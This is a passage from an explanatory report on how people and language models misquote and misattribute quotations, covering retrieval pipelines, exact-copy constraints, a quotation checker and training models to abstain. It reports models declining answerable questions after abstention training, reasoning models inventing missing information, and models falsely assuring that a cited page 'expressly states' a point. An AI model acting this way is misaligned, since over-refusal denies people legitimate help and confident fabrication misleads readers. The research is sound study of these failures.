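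People lose track of speakers for a different reason. In a 1993 review called *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argue that memories don't usually come with a label naming their source, so people infer it from details such as a voice, a place or how much effort an idea took. They make more mistakes when two possible sources are alike or when they judge in a hurry. On this account, someone who remembers little more than a witty remark about politics might reasonably attribute it to Churchill because it sounds like him.

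Reporters have notes and recordings, but their quotations aren't always exact either. In 1989 the linguist Adrienne Lehrer compared newspaper quotations with recordings of the events and found many differences in wording, though most changed the meaning little. Elizabeth Wade and Herbert Clark argued in 1993 that people who quote someone in conversation are mostly demonstrating what the speaker was like or what mattered in the remark, rather than trying to be exact, and that listeners understand this. A friend who reports that the boss "was like, absolutely not" isn't claiming that the boss used those words. In print, at least today, quotation marks do mean that the words are exact.

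### When readers accept invented speech

In his fifth-century BC history of the Peloponnesian War, Thucydides presents many speeches as direct quotations. Near the beginning he explains that he and his informants found it hard to remember the exact words. He therefore had speakers say what he thought each occasion called for, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they had said. Historians still disagree about how much of the speeches he composed himself.

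The first half of Thucydides' rule, that speakers should say what the occasion called for, describes a genre template well. Perplexity produced that kind of statement when it had a Birmingham council spokesperson say that the council was supporting affected staff. But Thucydides also held himself to the sense of a real speech, and he told his readers what he was doing.

American law allows something similar if readers know the quotations may not be verbatim. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, an appeals court had been willing to protect an altered quotation if it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and asked instead whether the change materially affected the meaning. It also accepted that readers may not take quotation marks literally if a work acknowledges that it recreates conversations from memory or is historical fiction. Vandermeersch's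 summaries, which he says he turned from paraphrases into quotations, came with no such notice, though they might have been easier to defend under the rejected rule.

### Likenesses and differences

Several of O'Toole's mechanisms closely resemble the model errors already described. ChatGPT attributed the reporters' words "trade war" to Justin Trudeau, a mistake O'Toole calls ventriloquy. Claude attributed parts of OpenAI's founding statement to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, an example of real-world proximity. The studies of long lists suggest that a model could attribute to a speaker the words of someone nearby in the text, just as a reader attributed to Chekhov the words printed near his name.

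The results are similar, but the causes may differ. A reader who confuses two speakers has usually forgotten where the words came from, while a model with a transcript in its input has the correct name available throughout. Source monitoring in people and binding in models both connect words with a speaker, but only people have to do it after the evidence is gone. The comparison works better when a model answers from memory, because it can learn a text without learning who wrote it.

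People and models both sometimes omit the speaker's name. Batbie's line circulated without his name before people credited it to more famous figures. When Berman and colleagues put the correct author in the input but asked only for the context of a quotation, Llama-4 Maverick failed to give the right name for 15% of quotations by white men and 26% of those by Black women. GPT-5.1 failed for about 4%. Once a quotation circulates without a name, someone else can claim it or be credited with it, so models could contribute to misattribution by people without ever naming the wrong person.

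It is harder to confirm that models favour famous people when they misattribute quotations. AttriBench found that models identify famous authors more accurately, but that finding doesn't show whom they name when they are wrong. If they favour fame, the wrong author should tend to be better known than the right one. Berman and colleagues have published their data and code, so someone could rerun the test and compare the number of search results for each wrong name with the number for the true author. A positive result still wouldn't separate a preference for fame from copying, since training text credits Churchill with many lines he never spoke. Testing models on quotations written after their training ended would help to exclude copying.

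Both people and models often keep the meaning of a statement but change the words. Sachs's listeners would have missed a change like Perplexity's rewording of Sharon Graham's statement about pay. But Perplexity made the wording more formal, replacing "can't afford" with "cannot withstand", for example, while the blogs made theirs plainer. A person relying on memory would be more likely to make the wording plainer. Gemini also moved towards formal written language when it corrected a French presenter's grammar.

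Two examples are far too few to establish a rule, but the comparison would be easy to make on a larger scale. Lerique and Roth's measures of word length, frequency and age of learning would work equally well on quotations a model has altered. If models consistently choose more formal words, their alterations probably reflect a preferred style more than imperfect recall. No one seems to have published such a test.

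Length could also help distinguish human errors from a model's. A blogger who wants to quote 40 words will probably paste them, so longer quotations contain fewer one-word changes than eight-word ones. A model answering from memory can't paste, so its long quotations should usually contain more errors than its short ones. But a model's memory for wording varies enormously from one text to another, while people's is poor for almost all texts. If a model has memorised a passage thoroughly, it may do far better than any person, as Llama 3.1 70B did with the first *Harry Potter* book.

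People and models differ most clearly in where the words come from. When people alter or misassign a quotation, they usually start with a sentence that somebody said or wrote, and the intermediate versions often survive. A researcher can trace the line credited to Chekhov back to a textbook, and from there to a film. A model can produce a sentence with no earlier version in a few seconds, for a single reader. If another reader asks the same question, the model may produce a different sentence, and neither can be traced unless someone keeps the chat log.

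Checking gets harder once someone publishes a model's invented quotation, because later writers can cite a dated source for it. People can then alter or misassign it like any other quotation, and a future researcher like O'Toole might trace it to a news site in 2026 and find nothing earlier.

Public copying provides some protection against misquotation that a private chat doesn't. If a thousand pages carry the right version of a sentence, a writer who gets it wrong has a fair chance of seeing the right one, or of hearing from a reader who has. This protection fails when the wrong version comes first, as it did with Obama's cave. A fabricated quotation in a chat has no correct version to compare it with, because the real speaker never said anything like it.

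People also invent quotations, which O'Toole calls concoctions, so models differ from people only in degree, though the difference may be large. In the test of Islamic quotations, most of the small models' false quotations had no real passage close enough to serve as a correction. No one has a matching figure for people, but it seems very unlikely that someone with a fair knowledge of scripture would make mistakes that were mostly invented verses.

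### Whether models confabulate

Some researchers would call such errors *confabulation* instead of hallucination. In medicine, the term describes how people with certain memory disorders, such as Korsakoff syndrome, may fill gaps in their memories with accounts they don't know are false. Andrew Smith, Felix Greaves and Trishan Panch argued for the term in a 2023 article, *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, partly because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. The term also fits because the results are fluent and not intended to deceive. It can cover misattributed quotations as well as fabricated ones, since patients often confabulate from real memories that belong to another time or place.

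In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to both "hallucination" and "confabulation". They argue that calling a false answer a confabulation implies that something unusual happened, even though the program predicts the next word in the same way whether the answer is true or false. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

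A model has no separate procedure for false sentences. But experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that features for familiar names help to determine whether it answers or declines, so there is something like a gap that the model can fill with an answer or leave open by declining. The medical comparison has a different weakness. A patient who confabulates has usually lost something, such as the memory of last week, while a model asked for an obscure remark by Dora Quill never had the remark in the first place. The model is not damaged either, since pre-training taught it to invent likely text.

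The term "confabulation" also fits some invented quotations much better than others. It fits a sentence made up to fill a slot in a news story well, but an editing tool that rewrites a quotation it has been given has no gap in its memory to fill. In a 2024 paper on detecting such errors, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues use a narrower definition that researchers can test. They define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes for irrelevant reasons when someone asks again. DeepSeek's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would meet this definition, but "Luke, I am your father" would not if the model gives it every time.

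## Trials of retrieval and of checking quotations against sources

Retrieval is meant to prevent fabricated quotations by supplying the speaker's words to a model that never learned them. However, the European Broadcasting Union found that assistants with web search still misquoted people in 2025. Errors can occur at any stage from the search to the writing of the quotation.

### From the search to the quotation marks

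Suppose a user asks what Dora Quill said about rivers in her lecture. The retrieval software has usually split its documents into passages and indexed them in advance. It ranks the passages by how well they match the question, using shared words or *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then adds the best few passages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer.

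| Stage | What can go wrong | Result for Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The software misses the transcript and returns an article about her career | The model has no words to copy and may answer from memory |
| Source | The page already misquotes her | The model copies the error exactly |
| Copying | The model rewords the sentence | "Accounts" becomes "books" |
| Attribution | The model connects the sentence with someone else on the panel | Henrik Aas gets the credit |
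| Punctuation | The model summarises her and adds quotation marks | Her argument about flood plains becomes a sentence she never spoke |

Searches fail fairly often even in small collections. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built a question-answering system on four American medical guidelines. They generated 222 questions from known sections so they could check whether a search found the right section. A standard word search included it in the top five results for 72.5% of questions, and a search with embeddings did so for 79.7%. When a language model chose from short summaries of the sections, it found the right one about 92% of the time. These figures slightly understate accuracy, because another section with the same information counted as a miss. But the questions came from the guidelines, which probably made them easier to match than a question about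 a half-remembered speech.

Some systems write an answer first and then look for sources to support it, which *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes from answering after retrieval. This method suits quotations badly because the model writes the words from memory, and the link only shows what a later search found. This may be one reason Gemini quoted a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*.

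### When the right author is always in the input

Berman and colleagues tested attribution with retrieval as well as from memory. For the retrieval test, they gave each model the quotation in question and the four most similar ones in their data, each with its author's name. When the researchers asked directly for the author, the models were nearly always right.

The results were worse when Berman and colleagues asked only for the quotation's context. GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-4 Maverick left out or misnamed the true author for at least 15% of quotations in every demographic group. The highest rate was 32%, for GPT-OSS-120B on quotations by Latino authors. Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 3% in every group, and GPT-5.1 ranged from about 4% to 12%.

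Adding "mentioning the author if relevant" to the same request made all the models nearly perfect at naming the author. They could evidently find the right name, so most of the earlier failures were probably omissions, which aren't necessarily mistakes when nobody has asked for the author.

Open search is much harder than this test, in which the collection always contained the exact quotation with the speaker's name directly beside it, and the search always returned it. The prompt also included similarity scores, so the right entry had a perfect score of 1.0. A web search might return three pages that credit Churchill and none that names the real speaker, or an article in which "she" could be either of two ministers. The test also asked models only for a name, so it didn't measure how accurately they would have copied the words.

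### Training models to quote

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to support each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. They first prompted an existing model to produce thousands of answers with quotations. Human raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and the researchers trained the model on the good examples. They then trained a second model to predict the raters' preferences, and used its predictions as a reward in further training and to pick the best of up to 64 answers.

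After the first stage of training, about 75% of the model's quotations matched the source exactly. The researchers then added software that blocked any word that departed from the source while the model was quoting. In the best set-ups, raters judged answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation.

Copying quotations exactly from sources didn't make GopherCite's answers true. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Some of the quoted passages were satirical, metaphorical or about fictional worlds. A system that treats every page it retrieves as reliable will have the same problem when a page misquotes someone.

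Other researchers tried to get models to quote accurately from memory. The 2023 study of prompts such as "According to Wikipedia" needed an automatic way to measure quoting, so *According to* introduced the QUIP-Score:

QUIP = 25-character strings in the answer that also occur in the corpus ÷ all 25-character strings in the answer

The prompts raised this score by 5% to 105%, depending on the model and the task. The score is useful for comparing prompts, but it is a poor test of a single quotation. If the corpus contains Quill's sentence, an exact copy scores 100%. In the version with "books", only two of the 28 strings of that length match, so one wrong word lowers the score to about 7%. But the exact sentence still scores 100% if it is credited to Aas instead of Quill.

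In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) used the score to train models, a method they call Quote-Tuning. They sampled several answers to each question, paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and trained the model to prefer the first. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on questions people had typed into Google, then tested it on similar questions and on questions from a Reddit forum.

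| Method | QUIP-Score, Google questions | QUIP-Score, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.9% | 26.8% |
| "According to" prompt | 36.2% | 28.0% |
| Best of 32 answers by QUIP-Score | 50.4% | 37.6% |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5% | 41.4% |

Training evidently changed how much the model quoted, and the change carried over to a different kind of question. But nearly half of the strings in the best result still didn't occur in Wikipedia, the corpus used for scoring. The answers also don't mark which words are quoted, so a reader would need the software to identify them. The method usefully makes a model's text resemble a trusted source more closely, but it can't guarantee that any particular sentence in quotation marks is real.

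### How accurately recent models copy

The medical study by Zhang and colleagues is a better guide to what models can do when they have the text. The researchers gave 14 models the same retrieved guideline sections and told them to attach a short exact quotation to every medical claim. Software then looked for each quotation in the section that the model had cited, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and similar details. A language model judged whether the genuine quotations fully supported the claims, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample. These are the results for half of the models:

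| Model | Quotations found in the cited section | Claims fully supported by a genuine quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 78.8% | 21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 13.2% |

Eleven of the 14 models passed the copying check at least 94% of the time, with no special training for the task. The other three were all small. Their failures may not all be fabrications, since an altered quotation or an exact one with the wrong section number would also fail.

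The better models went wrong in choosing what to quote. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted didn't mention 12 weeks. When another model searched the same sections for the missing evidence, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Opus 5 had usually read enough to justify its claims but quoted too little of it. A model that did the same in a news story would put a politician's real words beside a claim that goes further than the politician did.

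These conditions were favourable because the models received about four sections per question, the answer was normally among them, and there were no speakers to confuse. No published study seems to have measured how the number of false quotations changes when models are asked for the same quotations from longer and longer documents. Hagar and colleagues came closest in scale, with 300 documents about TikTok, but they counted hallucinations of every kind. Experiments on binding suggest that models would confuse speakers more often in a long transcript. Researchers could test the effect of length directly by hiding one interview in files of 5, 50 and 500 pages and requesting the same ten quotations each time.

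Models can misquote sources even when the text they are given is short. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested earlier methods in which a model mixes its own text with quoted passages. In technical fields, fewer than 40% of the quoted passages were exact in some cases. The context in each of the four test sets averaged no more than about 830 tokens, or roughly two pages.

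### Leaving the copying to software

The solution that Signé and colleagues propose is to restrict what the model can write inside a quotation. The model writes normally until it produces an opening square bracket. From then on, the software compares every possible next token with the retrieved documents and changes the model's score for it:

new score = old score, if the token continues an exact passage or closes the bracket
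new score = −∞, for every other token

A score of −∞ means a probability of zero. If the model has written "[A river keeps its own" and Quill's transcript is the only document with those words, it can continue with "accounts" or close the bracket, but it can't write "books". Every model tested copied almost perfectly, though the answers were somewhat less fluent. GopherCite had used a similar restriction in 2022.

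The restriction applies only inside the brackets, so a model can still write a false quotation in ordinary quotation marks unless the developer blocks this too. The model can also end a bracketed quotation too early. If Quill said, "I support the dam only if the valley is empty," then "[I support the dam]" matches the source exactly but is badly misleading.

Forcing a model to copy its quotations exactly does not ensure that they are relevant. In one comparison by Menick and colleagues, an earlier model without GopherCite's training had to quote this way, and raters found 20.7% of its answers plausible and supported. The figure was 42.1% when software instead picked the sentences that most resembled the answer. Both sets of quotations were exact, but the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

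In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers questions about research papers using only passages copied from them, so it cannot reword anything. They compared the passages it chose with those that researchers had highlighted by hand. The best system scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both irrelevant and missing words, and the best large language model scored 48.7. The test had only 20 questions, and a perfect score may not be realistic because the annotators found it hard to decide which passages were relevant.

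Anthropic's Citations feature goes further in separating writing an answer from copying quotations. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software first divides a document into sentences. Claude then writes its answer and, for each part, gives a code for the location of the supporting sentences. Ordinary software uses the code to copy those sentences from the document and returns them in a separate field, so Claude never has to write out the quoted words. Willison credits an earlier version of the idea to Matt Yeung, who called it Deterministic Quoting.

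An answer about Quill might then contain two pieces of text:

| Part of the answer | Who or what produces it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claude | Quill warned that rivers take back what people build on |
| Quoted source | Software | A river keeps its own accounts, and it always collects. |

Anthropic guarantees that the locations are valid, so the second row can't contain a fabricated or altered sentence. But the first row is ordinary model output, so Claude could misinterpret the sentence there, credit it to Aas, add a false quotation of its own, or make a claim without citing anything. A newer version of Anthropic's *Citations* tells developers who extract data from documents to check that every item has a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee one.

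Copying whole sentences makes it harder to cut a statement off halfway, though the next sentence may still change its meaning. Copying by sentence can also separate words from their speaker. In a transcript, Quill's name may appear only once, ten sentences before the one that Claude cites. Anthropic lets developers divide a document themselves and suggests doing so for transcripts. A developer could keep each speaker's name and words in one block, so that the name always comes with the quotation. If the transcript has the wrong name, or the document is forged, the software will still copy the false information.

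Little public evidence exists on how much the feature helps. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) quotes the head of Endex, which makes financial research software, as reporting that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. The figure combines two kinds of error and comes from a customer quoted in a product announcement that does not describe how Endex measured it. Still, a fall to zero is plausible for errors in the copied text, since the design prevents the model from making them.

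### A simple quotation checker

Publishers can't control how every writer's tools produce quotations, but they can check the results. A basic checker needs the quotation, the name of the supposed speaker and the source. Suppose the source is this extract from the transcript of Quill's panel:

> QUILL: A river keeps its own accounts, and it always collects.
>
> AAS: Then we should stop borrowing from it.

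The program first *normalises* both texts by removing differences that don't matter, such as capitals, double spaces and curly or straight quotation marks. It then searches for the exact string. If that fails, it looks for the most similar stretch of text of about the same length. Finally, it finds the name attached to the matching passage and compares it with the name in the draft.

| Step | "A river keeps its own books, and it always collects," credited to Quill | "A river keeps its own accounts, and it always collects," credited to Aas |
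|---|---|---|
| Normalise | No important change | No important change |
| Search for exact words | No match | Match |
| Search for near matches | Nine of ten words match, with "books" in place of "accounts" | Not needed |
| Compare speakers | Quill in both | Quill in the source, Aas in the draft |
| Result | Altered quotation | Misattributed quotation |

A checker that stopped after the second step would call the first quotation a fabrication and approve the second quotation. The last step is easy here because the transcript labels every speaker. In a news article, the checker would have to work out whom "she" refers to, and a person should probably confirm the answer.

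The near-match step should show an editor the difference instead of deciding whether it is small enough to accept. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) includes code that calculates

similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both texts

and labels any score of 0.8 or more "exact". If the passage is just Quill's sentence, the version with "books" scores a little over 0.9, so it would pass. The code also compares a quotation with a whole passage. A perfect 55-character quotation from a 600-character passage can score at most 0.17, which the code labels "inaccurate". Comparing the quotation with a stretch of similar length avoids the second problem, but no threshold can tell a harmless change from a serious one. Deleting "not" changes only a few characters.

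A near-match search will miss a quotation that has been thoroughly reworded. Perplexity changed nearly every phrase of Sharon Graham's statement about pay cuts, so a checker might well report the quotation as fabricated even if her real statement were in the file. Someone would have to read the source to see where the quotation came from.

### False alarms

Translation causes the most obvious false alarms. A German newspaper could fairly print Quill's opening words as "Ein Fluss führt seine eigenen Bücher", but nothing in the English transcript would match them. The quotation has to be identified as a translation, and then someone who reads both languages has to judge it. If an English writer translated the German back, "Bücher" could easily become "books". The alarm would be correct, although the writer's only carelessness was failing to find the original.

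An ellipsis also breaks an exact search. Zhang and colleagues split the quotation at the ellipsis and look for the pieces in their original order. They ignore pieces shorter than ten characters and require at least two longer ones. Under this rule, "A river … always collects" fails because "A river" is too short to count, even though the cut is fair. The rule can also be too lenient, since a false "never" between two ellipses would go unchecked if the pieces on either side were long enough.

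When a quotation comes from speech, the transcript used to check it may be wrong. An automatic transcript might contain "a river keeps its own a count, um, and it always collects". A reporter who heard the sentence correctly and left out the "um" would appear to have altered it. Newspapers accept this kind of tidying, and so did the Supreme Court in *Masson*. The near-match step will show the editor what differs, but the editor will need the recording to determine whether Quill said "accounts".

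A quotation with no match may still be genuine, because the remark may have gone unrecorded or the search may have fetched the wrong document. A checker should therefore report "not found in these sources" and leave the writer to find a better source.

A plain text search should come before a language model in checking quotations, although the model can cope with translations and pronouns. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice that a legal citation leads to the wrong page. Some of the hard cases that GPT-5 wrongly accepted came from passages that quoted their source word for word. In 92% of these, the quoted words weren't on the cited page, so a search for them would have found nothing, and it takes a fraction of a second. Across the models' errors of this kind, about two thirds came with an assurance that the page "expressly states" or directly supports the point.

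## Trials of training and instructing models to decline

A quotation checker can only catch a false sentence after a model has written it. Training or instructing the model to decline is meant to stop it from writing the sentence. Researchers have mostly tried this with short factual questions, because a program can easily check the answers. Nobody seems to have published a trial with quotations.

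### Training on "I don't know"

The simplest method is to change the model's training examples. *R-Tuning* (2023) presents a widely used version, which *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes in two steps. Researchers first ask the model questions with known answers and note which ones it gets wrong. They then replace the answers to those questions with a refusal such as "I don't know" and train the model on the edited set of questions and answers.

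*R-Tuning* applied the method to three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and compared them with models that answered everything. The R-Tuning models were much more accurate on the questions they chose to answer. This is partly because skipping hard questions should raise accuracy on the rest. The original model was also highly accurate on the questions its retrained version chose to answer, so the training seems to have taught the models which questions to skip rather than new facts. Larger models gained more from it.

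The method can also make a model decline too often. *R-Tuning* sorts questions by a single attempt at each. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes a variant that gives each question a correctness score and changes the answer to "I don't know" if the score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, two nearly identical questions that score 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels. A model that represents them in almost the same way can't learn both labels, and the researchers found that it often declined questions it could answer. Quotations would produce many such pairs, such as "What did Churchill say about democracy?" and "What did Churchill say about canals?", where a model may know a real quotation for only one.

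A model with retrieval needs different labels, because a retrieved document may contain an answer the model never learned. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* adds documents to the training examples and uses a refusal as the label only when the model can't answer even with them.

### Rewarding "I don't know" above a mistake

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5. It compares this reward with one that scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

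The training method compares each answer's score with the average score of all the answers sampled for the same question. The table shows this difference for four sampled answers. It leaves out a later step that rescales the differences.

| Sampled answers | Reward | Each of the three answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong, one "I don't know" | 1 for right, 0 for anything else | 0 | 0 |
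| Three wrong, one "I don't know" | 1, 0 or −1 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Three right, one "I don't know" | 1 for right, 0 for anything else | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Three right, one "I don't know" | 1, 0 or −1 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

With the simpler reward, the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, while training on questions it usually gets right teaches it not to decline. The share of questions it declines can therefore only fall, and in the *TruthRL* experiments it quickly fell to almost zero. With the three-way reward, the model kept declining a meaningful share of questions.

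*KARL* (2026) found that the three-way reward can also make a model decline too often. Early in training, most of the groups of sampled answers that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the model learns to decline before training has established which questions it can answer. Once every sampled answer is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and learning stops, which *KARL* calls an "abstention trap".

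The two results may differ because the models could initially answer different shares of the training questions. If so, training on exact quotations would be risky, because a model answering from memory would get most of them wrong and could easily learn to refuse them all.

Developers can also adjust the reward for declining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" earns a, then answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 moves that threshold from 50% to 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different rewards for declining and found that moderate ones cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

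### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of abstention, gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram but omits the dog's weight, which is needed to work out the dose. Other questions rest on false premises or have no known answer.

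Llama models of very different sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) declined about equally well on average. Training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. In two reasoning models, abstention was 24% lower on average than in the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning models often invented the missing information. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention got worse on one set of mathematics problems and didn't improve on another.

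Their explanation is that rewarding correct answers biases models towards definite ones. Comparing models saved at successive stages of post-training supports this, since abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages, then declined after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The models' written reasoning also expressed more doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline unsolvable ones. Both findings suggest that some models already register doubt and need to learn to act on it.

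The 24% figure is based on only two open models from early 2025, and a test of OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort gave mixed results. A separate language model labeled which answers were abstentions, and its labels matched human ones 88% of the time on a sample. The fall is still plausible, but the figure shouldn't be applied to the reasoning models of late 2026 without a new test.

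Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. A prompt that described when to decline made models abstain more often when they should, without causing many needless refusals. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found more needless refusals in a small test of 50 items. Instructions alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering when they should have declined, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable items.

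### Current rates of wrong answers

Results from 2026 are much better than those from 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, in which models can't search the web. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

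The share of wrong answers is calculated from the net score and the share of right answers. The last two columns of the table are also calculated. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from the Artificial Analysis standings of spring 2026, and those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from the standings published before Fable 5.2 came out.

| Model, at its highest setting | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Wrong, as a share of all answers that weren't right |
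|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the Claude models seem to have improved mainly by getting more answers right. Their share of partial answers and refusals stayed at about 9%, and when Fable 5.2 didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

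Artificial Analysis calls the figure in the last column the hallucination rate. It is probably a better guide than the net score for rare quotations, because models seldom have the answer to these requests. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. A small model can achieve a low rate by answering very few questions. If it answered 5% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 8%, it would get about 8% of all questions wrong and decline about 87%. It would give fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2 but would be nearly useless for looking things up.

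New models don't always decline more often than the ones they replace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, includes results from an earlier form of the same test. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Someone who publishes a model's quotations without checking them would still have reason to prefer Mythos 5, because it gave fewer wrong answers.

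*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model correctly answered 70.2% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of the short factual test that Kalai and colleagues used. On a harder test in 12 languages, Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of wrong answers among the models compared, at 12.1%, and tended to answer "Unsure".

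### How many right answers a refusal costs

If a model declines questions on which its chance of being right is p, it loses p/(1 − p) right answers for every wrong one it avoids. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests for quotations, the model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 200 requests, a 60% chance on each of another 200 and a 5% chance on each of the other 600.

| What the model declines | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost for each further wrong one avoided |
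|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 340 | 660 | – |
| The 600 least certain | 310 | 90 | 0.05 |
| Those and the 200 at 60% | 190 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 19 |

A model's first refusals lose few right answers for each wrong one they avoid, but this ratio becomes very high by the last refusals. In the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's refusals apparently lost only about one right answer for every nine wrong ones avoided.

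Some models could decline more often and lose almost no acceptable answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested how well models could describe particular people, places and other entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable descriptions in 38.8% of cases. But Llama gave false ones in 30% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3%. This shows that two models with similar knowledge can have very different error rates. It doesn't prove that Gemma could match Llama just by declining more, because the two models differ in other ways too.

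### Judging the wording as well as the facts

These methods treat an answer as right, wrong or missing. But a model can also respond honestly to a request for a quotation by paraphrasing without quotation marks and explaining that the exact words aren't available. If it can state Quill's position on flood plains but can't quote her, it could write: "Quill argued against new houses on flood plains. I don't have her exact words." This is more useful than a refusal and doesn't risk inventing a quotation.

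To choose well between quoting, paraphrasing and declining, the model has to estimate how likely its wording is to be exact and how likely its account of the person's opinion is to be fair. A reward could take both into account by giving, for example, 1 point for an exact quotation, 0.5 for a fair paraphrase, 0 for a refusal, and −1 for any false quotation or paraphrase.

| Request | Chance of exact wording | Chance of a fair paraphrase | Expected score for quoting | Expected score for paraphrasing | Best choice |
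|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous sentence | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.47 | Quote |
| An opinion reported in many articles | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.35 | Paraphrase |
| A remark at an obscure meeting | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.98 | −0.70 | Decline |

No published trial appears to have used such a reward, and existing methods could discourage models from paraphrasing. If researchers applied *R-Tuning* to quotations and graded answers word for word, an answer that gave the right opinion in the wrong words would count as a failure. The model would then learn to say "I don't know" even when it has useful information about the subject.

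The tests don't handle paraphrase well either. *AbstentionBench* counts caveats and partial answers as abstention. Quill's paraphrase would count, but so might a fabricated quotation followed by a warning that the wording could be wrong. A test for quotations would have to record separately whether the response used quotation marks, whether the quoted words were real and whether it included a caveat about the wording.

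The content can still be wrong after the quotation marks are removed, as it was in the corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*. A grader would therefore have to compare each paraphrase with what the person said, which is harder than a text search and leaves more room for disagreement.

Models also have to abstain in the middle of a longer text. A model writing a news story about the Marlow Ferry flood should write the story but leave out the mayor's reaction. A model can do very well on direct questions without learning this, because those questions don't test whether it adds quotations nobody requested.

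### Anthropic's rules on quoting real people

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps, and they include a rule on invented quotations. The 9 November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which gives the English prompt under an Indonesian title, states that Claude "avoids persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures". It also tells Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. Anthropic's *system prompts* from 2025 contain the same rule in almost the same words.

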